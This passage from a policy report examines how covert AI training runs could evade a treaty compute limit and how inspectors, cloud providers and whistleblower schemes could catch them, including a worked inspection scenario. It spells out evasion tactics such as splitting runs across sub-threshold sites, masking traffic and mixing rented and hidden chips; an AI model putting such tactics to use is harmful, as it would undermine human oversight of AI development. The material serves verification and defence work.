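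Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run afterwards. In the most expensive run, however, the model is trained on 51 times as much text as would be efficient, far beyond ordinary practice.

### How far the simulation extrapolates

All three figures are extrapolations from much smaller experiments. The largest run with this family of methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. He applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies.

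The cheapest result is the most credible because a run of 10^24 FLOP is only about twice the size of Covenant-72B, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than 200 times its size. Rahman believes operators could exceed the limits, but he calls the precise values above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. More cautious assumptions about one of the techniques would roughly halve the quality-adjusted result for a network of 2,000 sites.

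Some of Rahman's other assumptions favour the operator. He assumes that it has unlimited high-quality text, that every site delivers its updates on time, and that nobody discovers the operation for two years. He reports that the runs would still pass the limits in six months.

This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, because a couple of sites just below the registration limit could complete a banned run for less than the price of some houses. If the training limit is 10^26 FLOP or more, small sites look like a very poor way to cheat.

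### Volunteers and a funded operator

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) seems more reassuring. It finds that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of the leading models, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade. Their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models of the time. The computing used in their runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies, so catching up would take about five and a half years if both trends continued.

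Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates chips in several places and "decentralised" when many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Epoch AI looks at the decentralised case and asks how many chips volunteers and small companies would contribute. Rahman asks what one determined operator could do in the distributed case, assuming the money is available.

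Epoch AI judges volunteer training runs by whether they can catch up with leading companies, whose models keep growing, while a treaty limit stays where it is or falls. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a volunteer network for studying proteins, could in principle have delivered 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If volunteer runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would pass 10^25 FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's judgement therefore gives little reassurance to an inspector enforcing a limit that low.

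A volunteer project has to recruit in public, so inspectors could easily find it. Stopping it could be harder. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network whose members coordinate directly with one another has no obvious point at which a government could intervene.

### Evidence that remains when the sites are small

Splitting a run across sites makes each site less conspicuous, but it is less efficient, so the operator needs more chips in total. The operator also needs more premises, contracts and people. Rahman rates how well six countermeasures would work against a private operator and against a state.

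| Countermeasure | Against a private operator | Against a state | Burden on everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
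| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he recommends all but the first two. None of the six is rated "high" against a state.

Chip purchases are probably the most promising evidence. An order for $31 million worth of hardware, or several smaller orders with the same owner behind them, leaves the kinds of records that investigators already use in smuggling cases. An operator spending $1.6 million may look like any small company buying a few servers.

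After the purchase, each site still has to pay for rent, electricity and an internet connection. Even if the contracts for different sites are in different names, the money may come from one account. An inspector who finds one site should therefore ask who pays its bills and what else that person pays for.

An operator with more sites needs more people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the run. Suppose each person who knows about the run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 10 people, the chance of at least one report is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, but the reward means little to someone who works for a hostile state and can't leave the country.

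Traffic is much weaker evidence. The sites have to exchange updates, about every 38 minutes in one volunteer run, so many addresses might become busy at the same moment. Searching a whole country's traffic for that pattern looks hopeless. Rahman calculates that a site would need less than 40 megabits a second, below the average American household's upload speed of 57. Almost all internet traffic is also encrypted, and an operator can vary the timing. Once inspectors have found one site, though, the addresses it contacts could lead them to others.

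Inspectors would use that lead for short-notice inspections. The United States and Russia carried out 18 of these a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Some training software can keep a run going after losing several sites, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at once. That would also give staff at the other sites less time to remove evidence.

### A registration limit for memory

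The MIRI draft's registration limit at first covered only computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an operator could hold a large model at a site too slow to require registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) closes this gap by extending registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the total in 16 H100s.

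With less memory, the operator has to train a smaller model or split a larger one between sites, which is slow over the internet. According to Rahman, the largest model that fits at one unregistered site would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and an operator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI said in April 2026 that the rule would nearly double the cost of a secret run, but a month later Rahman put the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A determined operator could afford either increase. The extra sites probably matter more, because they mean more staff and contracts for inspectors to find.

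Rahman expects little inconvenience for honest users, since an eight-chip H100 server has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks have 13,824 gigabytes, or 192 per chip, so seven of those chips would exceed the limit. As ordinary laboratories and companies replace their old servers, many would have to register.

### Runs split between cloud providers

An operator could also rent its chips and split the run between several cloud accounts. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that the providers could detect this with information they mostly collect already. Their method has five steps:

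1. The provider records each job's total operations, its speed, and the data passing between its servers.
2. It labels the job "training" if all three figures exceed set thresholds, and "potentially training" if at least one does.
3. For each customer, it adds up suspicious jobs that ran one after another, in case they are stages of one run.
4. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
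5. If a combined total exceeds the limit on operations or speed, somebody inspects the customer.

The argument depends on the fact that an operator can add pointless work to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it is weakest for a run whose parts hardly communicate, but they argue that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a large, regular exchange of data between jobs.

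This sounds more optimistic than Rahman's view of traffic monitoring because a cloud provider knows far more than an internet provider. It knows who the customer is, how many chips each job uses and which jobs contact each other, while an internet provider has only encrypted traffic from millions of homes and offices.

Seferis and Fist argue for their method in theory but did not test it on real jobs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, and that all of them check customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Kryś and colleagues say that work on identity checks is moving too slowly. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, but Rahman's two-year estimate suggests that an operator might wait longer under a treaty.

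For a reporting rule at 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining any job above 10^24, or about 690,000 chip-hours on this report's base assumptions. The same ratio at a limit of 10^25 would lower the threshold to 69,000 chip-hours, which is 32 chips running for three months and would cost about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Many honest companies rent that much, but they wouldn't all need a visit, because the provider could first check whether their jobs exchange data with other suspicious ones.

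The method can't detect chips outside the participating clouds, so an operator might combine rented chips with a hidden site. The rented chips would have to exchange updates with an outside address. Seferis and Fist note that a normal training run doesn't need to do this, so the provider should report any job that looks like training and keeps sending data out of the building.

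## The inspection team, its interviews and its training

An inspectorate would have to recruit from several professions, because reading a power trace, tracing a cable and following a payment through a shell company take different skills. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where someone suspects a breach.

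*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes inspection visits as possible today and limited mainly by the labour they take. But it cites a scheme for grading AI audits whose top grade combines short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers call that grade "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could visit a data centre now with the operator's permission, but they might not catch an operator who had prepared for the visit.

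### Nine jobs

The division of work in this table is this report's own, based on the methods in the earlier sections. It does not come from a draft treaty.

| Job | What this person examines | Where such people work now | Mistakes this person would catch in colleagues' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning systems engineer | Job logs, checkpoints, code, re-run results | AI developers, cloud companies, universities | Mistaking heavy prompt processing for training |
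| Network engineer | Switch records, cabling, taps | Cloud and telecoms companies, trading firms | Treating servers that exchange gradients as separate jobs |
| Firmware and hardware analyst | Firmware hashes, restart counters, seals | Chip makers, security companies, university laboratories | Trusting readings from altered firmware |
| Electrical measurement specialist | Meters, circuits, electricity bills | Power companies, test laboratories | Accepting a log that lists working chips as idle |
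| Forensic accountant | Payments, contracts, invoices | Accounting firms, tax offices, police forces | Treating two companies with one owner as unrelated |
| Customs investigator | Serial numbers, shipping papers | Customs and export-control agencies | Accepting a count that matches only because nobody declared the other chips |
| Imagery analyst | Satellite and aerial photographs | Intelligence agencies, mapping companies, research institutes | Relying on a site plan that omits a building |
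| Interviewer | Staff members' accounts of their work | Police forces, regulators, existing inspectorates | Missing an innocent explanation that any technician could have given |
| Linguist | Documents and interviews in the original language | Courts, foreign ministries | Seeing a contradiction that exists only in the translation |

The linguist needs technical knowledge. In an English timesheet, "training, hall 3" might refer to a fire-safety course rather than a model. Chinese normally uses different words for training staff and training a model, and a careless translation into English would lose the difference.

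The customs investigator and the imagery analyst can work from headquarters, so seven people would travel. Firmware analysts may be the hardest to find. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students, and perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. An inspectorate that hired ten of these researchers would employ 5–10% of them.

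### A five-day visit to the example site

Suppose the team is making its first visit to the example site to check the operator's claim that its 4,096 chips ran only inference over the past 90 days.

Preparation starts two weeks before the visit. Avellar recommends that the operator send its inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, its shipping and receiving records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The accountant asks the electricity company for its own copies of the bills. The imagery analyst compares the site plan with old photographs, and the customs investigator looks up the serial numbers in export records.

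The team also needs permission to enter the country, which can take longer to get than the visit itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges member states to give two-year visas to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that a quarter of the 193 members either offered shorter visas or had not given adequate information, and that 51 had not named their points of entry. A month's wait for permission to enter would matter if a site could finish a forbidden run in 71 days.

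On the first day, the inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet against the list. Avellar notes that in the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. In its opening declaration, the operator then states that every hall served customers all quarter except hall 3, whose 200 servers were out of service for 30 days while contractors replaced the cooling pumps. The team has the operator hash all its logs immediately so that nobody can edit them unnoticed during the week. The operator stops moving equipment, and the inspectors draw 57 servers at random, the sample described in the section on counting chips.

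Two pairs of inspectors test the servers on the second day, which takes about nine and a half hours at 20 minutes per server. Every server is genuine. The machine-learning engineer picks inference records for a trusted cluster to re-run overnight, and all the results match the records.

According to the third day's measurements, the site should have drawn at most 3.5 megawatts with hall 3 switched off, but the electricity bills show an average of 4.6 over those 30 days. The operator says the servers in hall 3 were on but idle. The electrical specialist asks the staff to leave the hall idle for an hour and measures 0.6 megawatts, which leaves 0.5 megawatts unexplained. A working chip at this site draws about one kilowatt more than an idle one, so the unexplained power corresponds to about 490 chips working for the whole 30 days, or all 1,600 chips in the hall working for nine. At 40% utilisation,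 that is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the limit.

The operator now says its engineers ran stress tests after the contractors finished. That is plausible, because new cooling needs testing under load. But a stress test can draw as much power as training, and it leaves no answers or checkpoints that inspectors could try to reproduce.

The interviewer spends the fourth day with people who have different duties.

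| Person | Question | Answer | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling technician | When did the new pumps start? | On day 12 | The contractor's invoice and the door records |
| Operations manager | Who wanted the tests, and how long did they take? | The server maker, for about a week | The maker's service records |
| Network engineer | What was hall 3 connected to? | The storage network, from day 13 | Switch settings and the storage log |
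| Accounts clerk | Did anyone charge for the tests? | No | The service contract, which may include them |

Most of this fits the operator's story. A week of tests after day 12 would explain most of the extra power. But stress tests barely need the storage network, while a training run needs it to load text and save checkpoints. The network engineer says that staff always reconnect storage before a hall returns to service. The operations manager can't explain why the hall then stayed closed until day 30.

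On the last day, the inspectors preserve the evidence. They hash and seal copies of the relevant logs, and both sides sign the list of hashes. Avellar recommends photographs marked with the time and place and linked to the inventory records. The operator reads the draft report and adds its comments.

The report should call the result inconclusive. It should state that the sampled servers were genuine, that the re-run records matched, and that hall 3 used more power than idle servers would, either for stress tests or for undeclared training. It should also request the maker's service records and the hall's storage log by a fixed date. "No violation found" would be true but would mislead the next team, which has to add the unexplained 5 × 10^23 FLOP to whatever it finds.

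If the answers don't settle the matter, the inspectors can ask for more access step by step, as they would after a failed re-run. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues propose switching off some or all of the chips. They also suggest partial penalties, so that an operator can't split one large violation into ambiguous small ones. Switching off the whole example site would cost about $197,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, which seems excessive for a computation that is a twentieth of the limit. Under the MIRI draft, though, the same computation would be five times the limit for further training of an existing model, so a shutdown would be easier to justify.

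### What the inspectors may see

An operator won't admit inspectors who could leave with its models, code or customers' data. The team would therefore leave its phones outside, use instruments that both sides had examined, walk with an escort and let the operator's staff handle the machines. Both sides would review any photographs before anyone took them off site.

The amount of information released can also be limited. Baker and colleagues point out that a bare pass or fail reveals almost nothing, while a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or a little training data. A large model can take up terabytes, so an operator could allow more detailed results when something looks suspicious with little risk of leaking the model itself.

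Fixed software can keep test results secret, but it works less well when a specialist has to design each test from the results of the last, because it can't adapt to a surprise. Human auditors can adapt, but they would remember the results. Baker and colleagues think AI agents might eventually be able to adapt and still keep the results secret, since their memory could be erased afterwards, but the researchers don't know when such agents will be reliable enough.

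The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive computations. These centres would suit re-running computations from records, but they would not help an inspector who needs to see a particular hall at the inspected site.

A workable rule is that the operator may refuse a request if it offers another way to answer the same question. For example, it could black out the file names in the storage log but leave the sizes and times visible. The inspector is looking for files of several terabytes saved at regular intervals and doesn't need their names.

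### Comparing what staff say

Baker and colleagues group interviews with whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, because all three rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret.

The people who know about a violation vary with its type. Secret training at a declared site would involve AI engineers, the managers who ordered it, anyone who falsified the readings, and the staff who run the cluster. A hidden site would also involve builders, guards, suppliers, lawyers and accountants. The interviewer should choose people from several of these groups, because engineers who have rehearsed a cover story may not know details that others do, such as the day the cooling pumps started.

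The operator might leave the best witnesses off its staff list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking names against publications and social media, and asking whether each person has the knowledge their job requires.

Deciding who else should attend an interview is harder. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, many of which would also help to find a covert run. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a site's staff, and suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from a bullying inspector, but it would also keep them from speaking freely if their government had ordered the run.

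Baker and colleagues propose a way to interview employees without exposing informants. The operator would regularly send all relevant employees to an office secured by the inspectorate, and every visit would be the same length so that nobody could identify an informant from the timetable. Each employee would read the operator's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. Representatives of both sides would be present, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. At 20 minutes per employee, two interviewers could see 60 people in ten hours.

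The parties would agree on the permitted questions beforehand. If an inspector pressed for trade secrets, the employee could tell the operator.

Scher would fund research on lie detectors because even a weak signal could show where to look next, though he acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right for a treaty, since a false reading could endanger an honest witness at home, and comparing witnesses' accounts carries less of that risk.

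### Whistleblowers and their protection

A whistleblower can report a run that no inspector has thought to ask about. MIRI describes whistleblower protection as "low-hanging fruit" because it needs no technical research, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. Both he and Rahman take as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

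The notes to the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues mention both asylum and payment for whistleblowers, and Scher would extend asylum to their families. Rewards can tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirms the report.

If inspectors go straight to a room that a technician named, the operator can work out who talked. To protect the technician, they could inspect the room as part of a larger sample or wait for a routine visit, though waiting gives the run more time. The final report should rest on what the team found for itself.

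According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may have an interest in the outcome and will rarely reveal its source, so inspectors also need a meter reading or a document that both sides can examine to back up a tip.

These methods become much weaker when few people know about the run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. At the 1% chance of reporting per person assumed in the previous section, 287 people would give a 94% chance of at least one report. If fear of the state cut each person's chance to 0.1%, that would fall to 25%. If only 20 people knew, the chances would be 18% and 2%. Even these figures may be too high, because a state that vets and watches its staff discourages all of them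 at once.

Automation will probably shrink the group further. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. People would still have to build, power and repair the data centre for some time, so an interviewer may eventually learn more from electricians than from researchers.

Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions should regularly sign a statement that no banned work is under way. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

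### How nuclear and chemical inspectors learn the job

The IAEA recruits people who already have a profession. For its 2024 intake, it sought candidates with a degree and relevant specialisation in a subject such as physics, engineering or international relations, and at least five years' experience. New inspectors take an introductory course on the nuclear fuel cycle, the agency's role and the skills they will need, then work with a mentor before taking charge of a site or country. They travel for about 100 days a year and rotate between divisions, partly to keep them impartial. IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) advertised a three-year contract.

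The IAEA has also run a traineeship since 1983 for young professionals, especially from countries with little or no nuclear industry. It does not promise trainees a job afterwards (IAEA, 2026). The next course runs from 1 February to about 30 September 2027 (IAEA, *Participation Form*, 2026). An AI inspectorate would have a similar reason to train people from countries without large clusters, since Baker and colleagues suggest that citizens of third countries could conduct interviews.

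The OPCW's first course for inspectors is full-time and lasts about three months. It took 14 weeks for the seven inspectors who finished in 2020 (OPCW, 2020) and 12 weeks for the ten described in OPCW (2021). Later training is more specialised. In the year to July 2025, inspectors practised taking samples around live chemical weapons agents in Slovakia and role-played investigative interviews in Geneva. Eighteen took a course in diplomatic negotiation. The OPCW also rehearses challenge inspections, although no state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

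Practice of this kind matters because following a procedure correctly isn't enough. Avellar recalls that the IAEA's early inspections mechanically checked declared facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now considers a wider range of information about each country. That is a reason to train AI inspectors on whole cases, with documents, measurements and witnesses, as well as on individual instruments.

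### Pay, tenure and the pace of AI

An AI inspectorate would compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) puts pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000–130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000–3 million, roughly four to 37 times as much. The paper gives no source for these figures, but the lower range is consistent with the IAEA's 2024 job advertisement, which offered a starting salary and cost-of-living adjustment totalling about $94,000, tax-free.

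The pay gap affects only some of the nine jobs. Forensic accountants and customs investigators don't have million-dollar offers from AI companies, and more people can check a training log than can design a leading model. Paying 20 engineers $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 2% of the budget requested for the American export-control agency. Pay rules may be a greater obstacle than the cost, because the IAEA follows the United Nations pay system and a new body modelled on it would probably do the same.

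Keeping inspectors is another problem. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* offers a two-year contract and limits total service to seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this limit already causes a brain drain. With about 100 inspectors, the OPCW would have to replace at least 14 a year on average, but only 11 new inspectors completed training in the year to July 2025. The organisation says the limit makes it hard to maintain the right mix of specialists and pass on what they know. With member states' permission, it has rehired former inspectors since at least 2022 (OPCW, 2024), and OPCW (2025) extended rehiring to other staff in exceptional cases.

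AI also changes faster than chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspector who served for seven years would see three to 14 such cycles. Some turnover among the machine-learning engineers would therefore be useful, because new recruits would know the current software. Interviewers and accountants get better with experience, so there is little reason to make them leave.

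Pay and tenure also depend on who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95% of cases under treaties between two countries, while international organisations supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases under treaties with more members. The researchers favour a new international body for AI, but if an agreement began with only the United States and China, each side would more likely send its own people at first, on its own pay scale.

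### Ways to fill the gaps

Companies could lend engineers to the inspectorate for a year or two, which would bring in current knowledge, and the employer could make up the difference in pay. But secondment would also put one AI company's engineers inside its competitor's data centre. The IAEA forbids its staff to take instructions from any other authority, and an engineer who expects to return to a company can't easily meet that standard. Seconded engineers would pose less risk designing tests and maintaining the trusted cluster than visiting sites.

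Avellar proposes accredited private auditors, who could take over much of the routine counting and paperwork, but no scheme for accrediting them exists yet. The allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case shows the danger of letting the inspected company choose its own auditor. The inspectorate should assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Even then, a rival state may not trust a private company that answers to the other side's courts and government.

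Automated analysis would leave inspectors more time for work that needs people. Avellar expects language models to do much of the document review. Scher would have AI systems screen code and report only possible violations, but he warns that inspectors would have to confirm that the review took place every time and that nobody had manipulated the AI system doing it. Choosing a model would also be awkward, since the best ones may come from the companies under inspection.

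Inspectors could also live near the site. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Resident inspectors could have walked into hall 3 while the extra power was flowing. They would suit a few very large sites better than hundreds of small ones.

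A limited search found no trial inspection and no training programme for AI treaty inspectors in 2026, though a government or company could have run one without announcing it. In April, about 60 people spent two days at the Uppsala event analysing data on past arms-control treaties, but did not inspect anything. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a planning workshop in Berkeley with about 40 participants, and reports that the field lacks money and people, including data-centre network engineers, hardware-security specialists and arms-control veterans. It also calls the treaty-verification community in China "essentially nonexistent", which is a serious gap if Chinese inspectors are to visit American sites.

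Exercises at cooperating data centres would be the most useful next step, and they need no treaty. A host could set aside 64 servers for a week, at a cost of about $172,000 in chip time. One group would run inference on the servers, either alone or with a training run hidden on four of them, and a visiting team would have five days to decide which. Twenty such exercises, half of them without hidden training, would cost about $3.4 million and give a rough first estimate of how often a whole team is right. A team that raised no false alarms in the ten exercises without hidden training could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.
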